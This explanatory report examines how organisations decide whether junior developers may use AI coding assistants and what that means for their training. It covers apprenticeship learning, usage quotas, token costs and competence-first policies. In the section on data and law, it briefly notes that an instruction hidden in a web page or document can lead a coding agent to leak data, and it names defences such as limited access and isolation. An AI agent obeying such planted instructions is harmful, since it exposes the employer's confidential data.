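# Whether Junior Developers Should Use AI Coding Assistants: How Organisations Decide, and What It Means for Training the Next Generation

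## What junior developers learned on the job, and what coding assistants now do

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes, explains or repairs code on request. Organisations that employ software developers have to decide whether their junior developers, meaning people in roughly the first two years of paid work, may use these tools, from what point, and on what conditions. The decision is harder for juniors than for the rest of the team. Handing routine tasks to an assistant saves time for any developer, but juniors have traditionally become experienced by doing those tasks.

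### From small bugs to whole features

Developers mostly learn their trade through apprenticeship learning, which means doing its simpler work beside experienced people, whether or not anyone calls it an apprenticeship. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked at Microsoft before AI assistants were common. It draws on interviews with 32 developers who had just joined a team and 15 managers who had just taken on a new developer. One manager described a typical schedule. In the first week, the newcomer fixes a simple bug or changes a configuration setting, mainly to learn how the team releases a change. For the next two or three weeks, they fix small bugs and build simple features to get to know the code. Over the following three to nine months, they take on more bugs and features in one area and become the expert on it. Designing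 a new feature comes last.

In a follow-up survey, 86.1% of managers chose this simple-to-complex order for juniors, and 48.6% chose it for senior hires. Only 37 managers replied, all at Microsoft's headquarters, so the figures are good evidence of practice there but weaker evidence about other companies. Of the twelve developers who had instead started with the most urgent work, eight described their tasks as challenging, and one recalled having no confidence at all.

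Fixing a small bug teaches more than its size suggests, because the repair is often the smallest part of the work. For *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, Begel and Simon (2008) shadowed new Microsoft developers for two months during their first half-year. Their companion paper, *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, draws on 85 hours of observing eight recent graduates. According to notes on a talk by Begel, in Third Bit's *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), the newcomers read far more code than they wrote, and spent more of their bug-fixing time reproducing, reporting and sorting faults than debugging them. They could already program and design, but were bad at finding their way around a large old codebase, reproducing faults, and noticing when they were stuck.

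The best-known account of this kind of learning comes from the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger, in *Situated Learning* (1991). They call it "legitimate peripheral participation". It is legitimate because the group recognises the newcomer as a member, and peripheral because the newcomer starts at the edge, on tasks that the group needs done but where mistakes do little harm. Skill grows as the newcomer moves towards the centre. Newcomers also learn by watching. One interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) valued being free to sit in on meetings purely as an observer. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, apply the theory to AI and worry that if the low-stakes tasks go, the trade will lose part of the structure through which it produces experts.

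Much of what newcomers learn this way is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people gain mostly by practice and by watching experts. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on the apprentice who absorbs even rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself". *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) describes tacit knowledge in software as including the quirks of a company's own systems, the reasons behind a program's design, and a sense of where to look first when something breaks. One senior developer told the researchers about a web application stuck in an endless loop that showed no sign of the problem in live use, because its framework suppressed the error messages. A developer who has never seen that fault, or worked with someone who has, is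 unlikely to look for it.

All of this takes time to learn. Google tells new engineers that getting up to speed can take around six months, and gives each of them a mentor from outside their team, according to *Knowledge Sharing*, Chen and Barolak's chapter in the company's engineering handbook.

### Pull requests, code review and one small bug

GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a project's shared code. The pull request puts the description, the changed lines, the results of automatic tests and the team's comments in one place, so that colleagues can review the change before anyone merges it.

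In code review, someone other than the author reads a change, usually before it enters the shared code. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves.

Code review is meant to protect the code, but it also teaches developers. Google requires review for almost every change, however small, and its handbook describes knowledge sharing as one of the most important and underrated benefits. Developers tend to pick reviewers who know the part of the code they are changing. Those who become proficient in a part often become its owners and then review other people's changes. *Small-Group Code Reviews for Education* (Communications of the ACM, 2014), by a former Google engineer, describes review as a way to pass on knowledge that textbooks and manuals cannot easily capture.

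For example, suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly £50 complains of a delivery charge. Somewhere in the code, a comparison reads "greater than 50" where it should read "greater than or equal to 50", and a developer can fix it by adding one character.

A junior without an assistant first places a test order to reproduce the fault, then searches unfamiliar code for the line that sets the charge, probably guessing wrong once or twice. The junior works out why £50 fails and £51 does not, changes the line, writes an automated test for an order of exactly £50, and opens a pull request. The senior who reviews it asks whether the £50 is the total before or after a discount voucher, and mentions that the invoicing program has its own copy of the rule. Both points are new to the junior. The fix changes one character and takes an afternoon,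 and by the end the junior knows roughly how the shop handles money.

### The same bug at three stages of tool

Coding assistants have come in three stages, which *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) dates roughly to 2021–2023 for autocomplete, 2023–2024 for chat and 2024 onwards for agents.

Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines in the developer's open file, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. It helps very little with the delivery bug, because the junior still has to reproduce the fault, find the file and understand the comparison. Once the cursor is on the right line, the tool may offer the corrected version, and it will probably draft most of the test from the first few words. This saves the junior typing and some looking-up.

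A chat assistant takes a request in plain language and returns a block of code with an explanation. It can also answer questions about existing code. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) contrasts the hours developers used to spend reading an unfamiliar codebase with asking the assistant about it. Our junior pastes in the complaint and the suspect function, and the assistant points to the comparison and supplies the new line and a test. The junior still reproduces the fault, puts the change in place, runs the test, opens the pull request and answers the reviewer, but no longer has to work out why £50 fails. A conscientious junior can work it out first and use the chat to check the answer, but the tool doesn't require this.

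A coding agent carries out the whole task. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a language model in a loop that can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look things up in documentation, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Once somebody pastes in the customer's complaint, the agent searches the code, finds the comparison, edits it, adds a test, runs the tests, tries again if one fails, and opens the pull request. The junior's remaining work is to state the task, read the finished change and answer for it. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes this as a move from driver to reviewer.

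Reviewing code is work for a senior developer. An agent that searches the whole codebase may well find the second copy of the rule in the invoicing program. But only someone who knows the shop can say whether it means £50 before or after the voucher, and a junior who has never traced the code by hand may not think to ask.

Some products now combine the stages. *Agentic Education* notes that GitHub Copilot, which began as autocomplete, and Cursor, which began with chat, both now include agents. So a firm that permits "an assistant" is usually permitting an agent too, unless somebody turns the agent off.

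### What agents do in ordinary work by late 2026

The most autonomous agents now plan, write, test and submit a change without step-by-step approval, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security risks. The developer checks only the outcome, which may be a pull request or an application already in use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) lists feature development, debugging and code review among the tasks that agents handle, often with little human intervention. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) adds testing and migrations, which move code from one system or version to another. Five leading agents opened more than 456,000 pull requests across more than 61,000 projects in six months, according to a count cited in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

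That list overlaps uncomfortably with the Microsoft manager's schedule. The small bugs, simple features and tests that fill a newcomer's first months are well within what an agent can do.

Coding agents also get a kind of induction. Dong and colleagues collected 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a global technology company had written for their coding agent. The files cover naming rules, style guides, how to build and run the tests, and which existing helper functions to check before writing new ones. Juniors used to learn much of this from review comments. The files could help them too, though by definition they leave out tacit knowledge.

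Checking code has not become easier as quickly as generating it. One senior engineer whom Yu and Moon interviewed said that generating code now takes very little effort, while verifying it takes a great deal. That makes the ability to judge code, which junior developers used to learn on the job, more valuable.

### Output now, skill later

Assistants can raise a team's output this month, but any loss of skill appears years later, when the firm needs senior developers and has fewer good ones. Firms can lose this skill in two separate ways.

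Juniors may learn less because of how they use the tool themselves. A junior who lets the assistant find and explain the delivery bug may close the ticket without learning how the system fits together. This is cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do the thinking a person would otherwise do. It differs from deskilling, the loss of a skill already held, because the junior never had the skill. Yu and Moon heard versions of this from all eight of their younger interviewees in South Korea. One got the same grade in two similar courses but felt that in the one where he used ChatGPT heavily, he had mainly got better at using ChatGPT. The eight were students and recent graduates who had not yet started work, so their accounts concern coursework, and feeling that they learned less is a poor measure of what they learned.

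The other route is for seniors to give the work to an agent instead of a junior. A senior who once passed the delivery bug to a newcomer can now give it to an agent and have the change back before the newcomer would have found the file. Chen and Barolak describe an older form of the same temptation, in which an expert thinks "It's faster for me to do it" and the team never learns how. Agents make that thought true far more often. One of the six seniors in Yu and Moon's study, a start-up founder, had let many of his juniors go and noticed no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing that a junior did better than a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work as before and learned much the same from it, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes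 protect junior work where they exist. Their fourteen interviews, with people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can show that both situations occur but not how common either is. Whether junior hiring has already shrunk as a result is a separate question, because other things also affect hiring.

Ide models the long-run effect of automating routine work. Each expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done, which are split between machines and novices. Novices can't afford to pay for training, so they do routine work in exchange for it, and each ends up with the skill of the expert they worked for. When machines take over more of the tasks, output rises at once. But if a top expert who needed four novices now needs three, the fourth works for a less skilled expert, learns less, and later has less to pass on. Growth can therefore slow even if no entry-level jobs disappear. This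 result depends on the assumptions. Ide also shows that if automation frees enough of the best experts' supervising time, they can take on more novices than before, and skill spreads faster.

The two routes call for different remedies. Taking the assistant away from juniors may mean they still have to struggle with their tasks, but it does nothing to ensure they keep getting tasks when their seniors have agents. That requires a decision about who gets the work, which one team in Yu and Moon's study has made. Its newcomers start with a fix as small as adding a missing full stop to a live product, and take it through the pull request, review and release themselves.

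Most organisations start by setting rules for the tool, and these rules fall into three main types. A competence-first policy withholds the assistant until seniors judge that a junior can do and check the work unaided. An open-access policy gives juniors the same assistants as everyone else from the first day, and sometimes requires juniors to use them. A guided-access policy lets juniors use assistants but combines this with teaching, explanation or senior review.

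## Who sets the rules on coding assistants, and on what grounds

Most organisations seem to start from concerns about data, law, quality, speed or cost rather than from how juniors learn, and they tend to write one set of rules for all their developers. Their juniors then end up under a competence-first, open-access or guided-access policy that wasn't chosen with them in mind.

### Who decides

Developers often begin using assistants before anyone has made a rule. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed one manager at each of 11 organisations, eight of them in Sweden, about their rules for chatbots. Only three had a formal policy document, and a fourth put its rules in the terms that staff see in the chatbot. Most of the others told staff the rules in conversation, by email or in a company-wide announcement,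 sometimes in a single line such as "do not share confidential information". Two of the large companies had their legal team write the policy or paid consultants to research and draft it, but small companies often had no lawyers to ask.

When a policy is unwritten, a lot depends on the team lead and the deadline. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, all of whom used AI in their daily work. Eight worked at companies that allowed it but gave no training in it, and three had deadlines set on the assumption that they would use it. Only one had structured training, and one had a team lead who opposed AI. The researchers recruited most of them through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each situation is. Still, a junior developer who can't meet the deadline without an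 assistant has to use one, whatever the official policy.

### Data, contracts and the law

Managers most readily cite data security as grounds for rules on coding assistants. Almost all the managers Khojah and colleagues interviewed feared that a developer would paste company secrets or customer data into a prompt, but they disagreed about what counts as a secret. One aviation company treats its source code as its main asset and tries to keep it hidden. An eye-tracking company is willing to let the code editor Cursor index much of its codebase because the tool then works better.

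The contract with the supplier often settles what staff may do. Suppliers can often retrain their models on what people type into a free subscription, so companies without a licence concentrate on what their developers must never paste in. A company with a business licence can turn this retraining off and restrict staff to the approved tool. A company can also keep its code in-house by running a model on its own machines. *Generative AI in Software Development* points out that the company then has to buy the hardware, settle for an openly available model and take responsibility for any security failure. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and justice databases, completed the report in June 2026.

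Agents increase the security risk because an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow it and leak data. The usual defences are to limit what the agent can access and to run it in an isolated environment. These apply equally to junior and senior developers.

Managers in the study by Khojah and colleagues also worried about fines under data protection law, and several mentioned the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act. Three companies relied on ISO 27001, an information-security standard under which they sort their data by sensitivity. The three companies in aviation and car-making, where faulty software can kill people, had the strictest rules and kept chatbots out of software development altogether.

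Juniors at those companies work without an assistant, as they would under a competence-first policy, but becoming competent won't end the ban because it was imposed for other reasons. The interviews date from 2025 or earlier and concern chatbots, so some of these companies may have changed their rules since.

### Code quality and who can check it

Concerns about quality lead some companies to treat juniors differently. The head of an education company told Khojah and colleagues that some juniors took the chatbot's answers "too much for granted", and other managers shared the concern. In some companies, juniors could not use chatbots independently until they had behaved responsibly and earned trust, although the written policy did not always mention this.

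That comes close to a competence-first policy, but these companies' reason was to protect the product from careless use. A junior could presumably pass by using the chatbot carefully, without showing that they could write the same code alone. Amazon's reported rule that seniors must sign off juniors' AI-assisted changes also seems meant to protect the product.

The evidence goes out of date quickly, so it is hard to say how much protection the product needs. eu-LISA cites a 2021 test in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions contained security weaknesses, and a much later analysis of public code in which 87.9% of the AI-generated code had no identifiable weakness of the listed types. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. The agency expects assistants to close the quality gap soon. Most of the companies in the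 interviews put AI-generated code through the same review and testing as other code, which leaves the extra checking to the reviewer.

Open-source projects publish their rules, so researchers can survey them. Anyone may propose a change to these projects, and the maintainers who review it may know nothing about the contributor. Of the 118 policies covered in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 51% welcome AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them, in some cases with an outright ban. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 98.2% of the policies in its sample of popular projects deal with code contributions and 70.5% with human involvement. Just over half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% deal with accountability. The remaining categories are communication and the handling of bugs and security problems. No category covers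 learning, which is understandable because maintainers have no duty to train strangers, but an employer who uses one of these policies as a template will have to add rules on it.

### One ministry's written strategy

The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (2026), a public draft dated 12 June, covers most of these grounds. The ministry's teams had been adopting tools, mainly GitHub Copilot, on their own, with no approved list or standard settings.

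The draft divides the decision between two levels. A central technology office approves tools, handles contracts, fixes security settings and monitors use. Each delivery team then chooses from the approved list, which starts with GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and AWS Kiro. Anyone who uses an agent must also use the ministry's standard prompts, which apply its coding and security rules to the agent's work. Teams have to review and test AI-generated code before merging it, and they remain accountable for it.

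The ministry puts security above speed. It will reject any tool that can't meet its security baseline, however capable. It will then judge the approved tools on productivity, code quality and security, fit with its existing systems, and cost. By March 2027 it wants all use to be on approved tools with confirmed security settings, and no confirmed data exposures. It also wants at least 75% of engineers to be satisfied with the tools, and at least half of the teams using them to report a measurable productivity improvement.

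The draft does not mention juniors, mentoring or skill-building. It uses "training" only to refer to suppliers training their models on the ministry's code and data, and "developer experience" to mean how easy a tool is to use. Because the draft makes no distinction by seniority, it amounts to an open-access policy.

This document is still a draft, and the ministry may well deal with its juniors' development in other documents. The draft also provides for role-based access to tools and models, so the ministry could treat juniors differently. But as the draft stands, the ministry could meet all its targets while its juniors learned less, and this would not appear in the figures.

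The other documents rarely mention learning either. eu-LISA's 24-page report has one sentence on it, which warns that organisations may lose their talent pipeline if they hand most junior work to AI, and the report proposes nothing to prevent this. The Indian IT company that Khojah and colleagues describe repeats its policy training every six months for new employees and juniors, but such training mainly covers what staff may not do with a chatbot and how to use one well. Valon, an American mortgage company that withholds assistants from its juniors, is unusual. These few documents can't show how many employers think about learning when they set access rules, since some may leave it to managers, but they suggest that the people who approve the tools seldom have to consider it.

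### The push to use AI

Pressure to deliver quickly pushes in the other direction. Feng and colleagues studied how both kinds of pressure reach individual developers, using a sample of 20 software engineers in the United States and Canada. Ten were seniors with at least five years of full-time experience. The other ten were juniors with a year or less, so they were all in the first half of the junior stage.

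The study had three phases. First, five seniors broke down tasks from their own work to bring out the tacit knowledge involved, and rated the examples so that the researchers could choose one realistic debugging exercise. Next, each junior spent up to 30 minutes on that exercise with Cursor. The program froze without showing an error and contained three separate bugs. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. In the last phase, the other five seniors each reviewed the code, prompts and written reflections of two juniors. The researchers also interviewed all 20 participants about AI at their own companies.

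The researchers concluded that company rules determine how engineers use AI before individual preference matters. Seven of the 20 engineers could use only approved tools for which their company had contracts. Three worked for companies that banned agents and offered only old versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Another three had to use particular tools, such as Cursor, regularly. Four could not name a clear policy. Even so, 16 of the 20 said their company actively pushed them to use AI. The rules that the researchers list cover approved tools, confidential data and expected use, and none sets separate terms for juniors.

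Within those limits, preference still mattered. One junior felt pressure to use AI but often avoided it to learn as much as possible early on, reasoning that an agent might make the work faster this time, "but I might not be faster next time". This junior, who knew little JavaScript, was the one who fixed none of the bugs, and afterwards wished they had relied on the agent a bit more. Time pressure also played a part, as four of the ten juniors said they would not have used AI on the exercise if they had had a lot more time.

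The juniors' average rating of their confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 out of 5 before the exercise to 3.3 afterwards. Six of the ten lowered their rating, including all three who had started at 5. The study can't show that agents erode skill, because no comparison group attempted the exercise without an assistant. Half an hour with an unfamiliar program that hides its errors might lower anyone's confidence, and the three who started at 5 had no room to raise their rating. The lower ratings may also have been more accurate.

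The sample also limits the other figures. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn and referrals, and collected the data in the summer of 2025, when agents were less common at work. Sixteen out of 20 is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies push AI today. The range of rules is more reliable, because a few well-described cases are enough to show that strict bans on agents and compulsory use existed at the same time.

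### What happens when a company counts queries

Some companies set quotas for using AI assistants. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that set one for about 5,000 employees in sales, research and development, technical support and administration. The assistant was a chat tool for finding and summarising the company's own documents and records, so this is not a study of developers or coding assistants. It is still useful because the researchers, who work at the University of Hong Kong, had the full text of every query and could check what people did to meet the quota.

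The company opened the assistant to staff in March 2025, and by the end of that month only 14.8% had tried it. It then required everyone to make 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they fell short again. The requirement got more people to try the tool, and by the end of June 59.1% had used it at least once.

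However, much of the use was for show. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were either unrelated to work or exact repeats of ones the employee had already sent that month. Among people who used the tool in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity was low for the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days.

In July, after complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others followed later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This let the researchers compare employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not, month by month.

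The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Around 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task queries. The number of non-repeated, work-related queries barely changed, and the most relevant ones increased. Among sales staff, the only group with individual performance figures, monthly sales rose by 7%.

The study shows fairly convincingly that a usage count can rise a lot without any increase in useful work. But the sales result comes from only eight branches, and the researchers can't tell whether staff sold more because they wasted less time or because they used the tool better. The study also doesn't show that 100 was the right number. People still bunched at the new threshold, 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task, and no branch dropped the quota altogether.

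A quota also makes the junior developer who most wants practice look like the one who has failed to adopt AI, because working out an answer by hand doesn't count towards it. Asking an assistant why an order of exactly £50 is charged for delivery and telling it to fix the problem each count as one query, although asking why probably teaches more.

### The retreat from maximum use

Software companies tend to count tokens instead of queries. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and suppliers charge by the number a model reads and writes. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, sometimes just to look productive. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, after the practice raised concerns about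 computing costs.

An unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use, according to an Axios report that Osmonbekov cites. For a single developer, the cost is usually much lower. eu-LISA quotes an estimate by Anthropic that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs employers less than €30 per active day for 90% of users, or up to about €600 over twenty working days. Using teams of agents can raise the cost sharply.

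The bank UBS estimated that about 60% of organisations were worried about token costs by the summer of 2026. *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this estimate and describes an AI firm whose spending on Anthropic's models rose from $20,000 in December to almost $1 million in July. The firm did not want its staff to stop using the models, but it introduced alerts for anyone who passed a monthly threshold and planned to keep administrative staff off the most advanced models. Uber also limited spending.

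A budget cap has little to do with learning, though it looks like a restraint on juniors' use. Juniors given a cheaper model to save money can still hand their thinking over to it, and they will have worse answers to check. A cap might unintentionally push some juniors to try a problem themselves first.

In October, Amazon set out its new position in a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo calls measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed". Terkowitz, a vice president and senior engineer, warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and make the code more complicated. According to the memo, if an engineer's work gains nothing from current AI tools, that "is a finding, not a failing" (quoted in Osmonbekov), and the engineer should document why and take it to their manager.

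This is a retreat only from maximum use. In the same memo, Terkowitz told engineers who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible, and wrote that usage figures still correlate well with the results that matter. Managers are to find out why the lightest users on their teams use AI so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output has grown in line with their use. Shopify has moved in a similar way. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, once told staff that using AI was "a baseline expectation", but in September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated code and emails that leave colleagues with more to review.

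An engineer at Amazon can therefore turn down an assistant that doesn't help with the work. A junior who wants to fix the delivery bug by hand has a harder case to make, because the assistant would help. The junior is refusing in order to be better at the job in two years, which a manager can't measure by comparing this month's usage with this month's output.

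## The case for withholding assistants until a junior is competent

Some senior developers make this choice for their juniors. In *Why I’m not letting the juniors use GenAI for coding*, Luke Plant says one of his first rules for the beginners he trains is to switch off GitHub Copilot and any other assistant that writes code in the editor. Plant, who has programmed professionally for more than 25 years, writes, "I want the junior developers to become senior developers", and says he also wants them to enjoy programming.

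His post sets out the reasoning behind a competence-first policy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who uses an assistant has to check its code, and checking code takes much the same skill as writing it.
2. Developers gain that skill by writing a lot of code, getting some of it wrong and finding out why.
3. An assistant that writes the code takes away most of this practice.
4. Juniors should therefore learn to write code first and get the assistant afterwards.

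People can accept this argument and still think highly of the tools. Text Blaze's *The Blaze "No AI Summer" Internship*, a job advertisement from May 2026, bars interns from using AI for the summer. The company sells productivity software that includes AI, uses AI extensively itself and estimates a double-digit productivity gain from it. It is deliberately giving up that gain with its interns because it believes over-reliance on AI has held back new junior engineers, and it tells applicants, "We want to train you, not LLMs" (large language models).

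### One bad line in a working script

Plant's example comes from a small job of his own, in which he wanted to combine test data from two SQLite databases into one. To explain the difficulty, he imagines that each database has a table of houses and a table of rooms. Each house has an ID number, and each room lists the number of the house it belongs to. Both databases number their houses from 1, so the merge has to give the second database's houses new numbers and then update their rooms to match.

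Suppose house 1 in the second database becomes house 4. The script records the change and looks it up when it processes the rooms. Plant asked an assistant for a script like this, warning it to be careful about the IDs, and within minutes had a few hundred lines that worked more or less first time.

He cared about the data, so he closely read the part that handled the IDs. If an old ID was missing from the notes, the script kept it. A kitchen from the second database would still be labelled "house 1" and would end up at 45 Main St without warning. A shorter, simpler line would have stopped the program with an error, which Plant thinks is far better because somebody would notice.

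Nothing went wrong on the day. The rest of the script was correct, the notes were complete, and an ordinary test would probably have passed. The bad line would do damage only later, for instance if someone reused the script elsewhere or if another program added houses during the merge. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what the line would do in situations that haven't arisen yet.

Plant thinks the model was a Claude model or DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the example is poor evidence of how often a late-2026 assistant makes such mistakes, though it is better evidence of how hard they are to spot.

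Plant is more interested in code review. If a junior wrote the line, he can ask what they were thinking. They may have assumed that carrying on is always better than crashing, a common belief, and correcting it should prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Or they may have been guessing, in which case he sends them back to basics until they can "explain and justify every last jot and tittle of code they produce". If an assistant wrote the line, the junior has no reasoning for him to correct. He can tell them to check more carefully next time, but they don't yet know what to look for.

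This argument is persuasive, but probably slightly too strong. A reviewer can still explain why a silent fallback is dangerous, and some juniors will remember the explanation even if they didn't write the line themselves. But Plant doubts they would remember it if their own minds weren't engaged when the mistake was made. He bases his argument on long experience and general ideas about expertise, such as the need for many repetitions and quick feedback. He has not compared juniors trained in different ways.

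### Desirable difficulties and productive failure

Research on learning gives him some support. In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork described "desirable difficulties", conditions that make people perform worse during practice but later remember more of what they learned and apply it better elsewhere. Standard examples are spacing practice out over days and trying to recall an answer before looking it up.

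In Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure", some learners tried to solve unfamiliar problems before being taught the method, and failed, while others had the lesson first. Those who had struggled first ended up significantly better at understanding the concepts and also better at applying them. Yu and Moon, who apply this idea to junior developers, explain that a failed attempt helps a learner recognise which features of a problem matter. They also conclude that smooth, successful work early on is often a sign of shallow learning. This implies that a junior who closes tickets quickly in the first month may be the one learning least.

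The same findings imply that a competence-first policy also needs seniors with time to teach. Kapur's learners got a lesson after they failed. A junior who spends an afternoon lost in the delivery code, and then gets a one-word approval from a busy reviewer, does not get that lesson. And Bjork's difficulties are desirable only if the learner has enough background to overcome them.

Not all struggle is useful, either. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer quoted by Willison (2025), describes juniors who use an assistant to find candidate APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. They spend twenty minutes comparing the options instead of the three hours they would once have spent searching, and use the time saved to learn. If Beck is right, a blanket ban preserves a good deal of drudgery along with the practice. But he is describing juniors who use the tools well, and he doesn't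 show how many do.

Evidence from law also weighs against the claim that assistants remove learning. The Signal, a newsletter, describes a three-month trial that randomly gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. When everyone then worked without AI, the lawyers who had been using it did better by 0.32 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the 63rd percentile. These lawyers were already professionally trained, so the result is a weaker guide to complete beginners. By contrast, an Anthropic trial with developers found lower scores among those who had used an assistant.

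### A summer, three months or eighteen

An employer that withholds assistants until juniors are competent has to decide when that is, and Plant doesn't say. He suspects that even mid-level developers will grow much more slowly if they hand over significant parts of their programming. He also says he could not have built his latest software with only 15 years' experience, and no employer could withhold a standard tool for that long.

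An update Plant added in March 2026 suggests a more workable version. By then he had used coding agents to produce substantial, high-quality projects while writing very little of the code. But he kept programming on related work himself, and chose which skills to neglect. He was content not to improve his C++, which he needed for one library, but planned to write a project in Rust entirely by hand because he wanted to become good at it. Under this approach, the decision to use an assistant depends more on the skill than on the developer's rank. That suits a disciplined developer, but a junior may not know which skills they will need.

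Other proposals set a fixed period. *If AI Makes Experienced Developers 19% Slower*, an undated online discussion, opens with a manager of more than 80 engineers who asks whether to restrict AI for juniors' first 12 to 18 months. The manager describes one junior, eight months into the job, who spent three hours rephrasing the same question to Claude and ChatGPT. The manager thinks an experienced developer would have spotted the fault in 15 minutes. The junior couldn't read the error report well or use a debugger to test a theory.

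Under the manager's proposal, juniors would write all code for live products themselves for 18 months. During that time, they could use an assistant for documentation and tests, subject to review, and for exercises with a mentor. From then until the end of their fourth year, they would have full access but would have to explain any heavily AI-written code in the pull request.

One reply describes a similar scheme already running. New hires can't use an assistant for coding in their first three months, then can use it only for documentation, tests and routine code until month 18. Reviewers ask them to explain a function, predict what would break if a particular part changed, and say how they would test an unusual case. Anyone who can't answer rewrites the code without AI. The posters can't be identified and have measured nothing, so the thread shows what a detailed policy might look like but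 provides very little evidence about whether it works.

A fixed waiting period is easy to administer and hard to dispute. But it makes a junior who is ready after six months wait another year, and it gives access to one who still can't check the code an assistant writes.

### Valon's rule, and the engineers it leaves out

Valon, a 320-person New York company that makes software for administering mortgages, no longer gives new starters in finance, human resources and operations AI tools on their first day. They get access once their manager thinks they know the job well enough to catch the AI's mistakes. Smith (2026) describes the policy in *Valon's AI onboarding rule*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider.

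The rule also covers senior recruits, so competence means knowing the job at Valon, however many years someone has worked elsewhere. The same could be said of software. An experienced developer who joins the online shop knows no better than a junior whether £50 means before or after the voucher.

Andrew Wang, Valon's chief executive and cofounder, called it "a weird decision" for a company so committed to AI. He had seen new hires use expensive models for simple tasks and hand in work that experienced colleagues had to correct. Regulation probably adds to the worry. In *Working at Valon Labs*, a profile on a recruitment site, Hugo quotes Wang on an "in front of Congress test" for mortgage decisions in general: the company must be able to explain any decision, and being right 99 times out of 100 is no defence.

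Saving money was also a reason for the restriction. Valon's AI spending was reportedly running at $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly $50,000 per employee, and the company expects the restriction to reduce it to $4 million to $5 million, or about $14,000 per employee. A cut of around three quarters is a lot to get from new starters outside engineering, so either they were extraordinarily heavy users or the figure includes other savings. With so much money at stake, it is hard to tell how far concern for learning drove the decision. Wang does present learning as an aim, but he admits he hasn't solved it and asked anyone with a better idea "of how to make sure people learn" to tell him.

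Valon's engineers can use AI tools from their first day because, the company says, colleagues already review code before it ships, which catches bad output. Valon is therefore an example of open access for software developers, though supporters of competence-first policies might cite it.

Whether the exemption makes sense depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to keep bad work from reaching customers, a software team with careful reviewers needs a ban much less than a finance department where nobody checks the spreadsheet. But review can protect the product without teaching the author anything. A senior can correct the bad line in the merge script in a minute, and the junior who prompted for it may be no better at spotting the next one. If Valon's aim is for people to learn the job, its argument applies to junior engineers as much as to anyone in finance.

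The exemption also relies on reviewers having the time and skill to check the code. Plant admits that he is unlikely to check generated code carefully when he is using the assistant to save time. Today's reviewers mostly learned to review by writing code themselves, so the review that makes the ban unnecessary now may depend on skills that the exemption lets the next group skip.

### Hidden use, untrained gatekeepers, slower work and lost candidates

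Juniors may use the tools even if their organisation withholds them. Smith says 42% of employees use AI in secret but gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight. There is better evidence that employees have a reason to hide it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. Supervisors had a 68% chance of trusting employees who had not used AI and a 24% chance of trusting those who had.

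Hidden use especially harms Plant's method because his review conversation works only if the junior wrote the code. A junior who is breaking a rule will invent a reason for the bad line. Hidden use may also be worse for security than open use, since someone without an approved tool may paste company code into a free one. Asking juniors to explain and modify their code in person would reveal some hidden use, but a well-prepared junior could still avoid detection.

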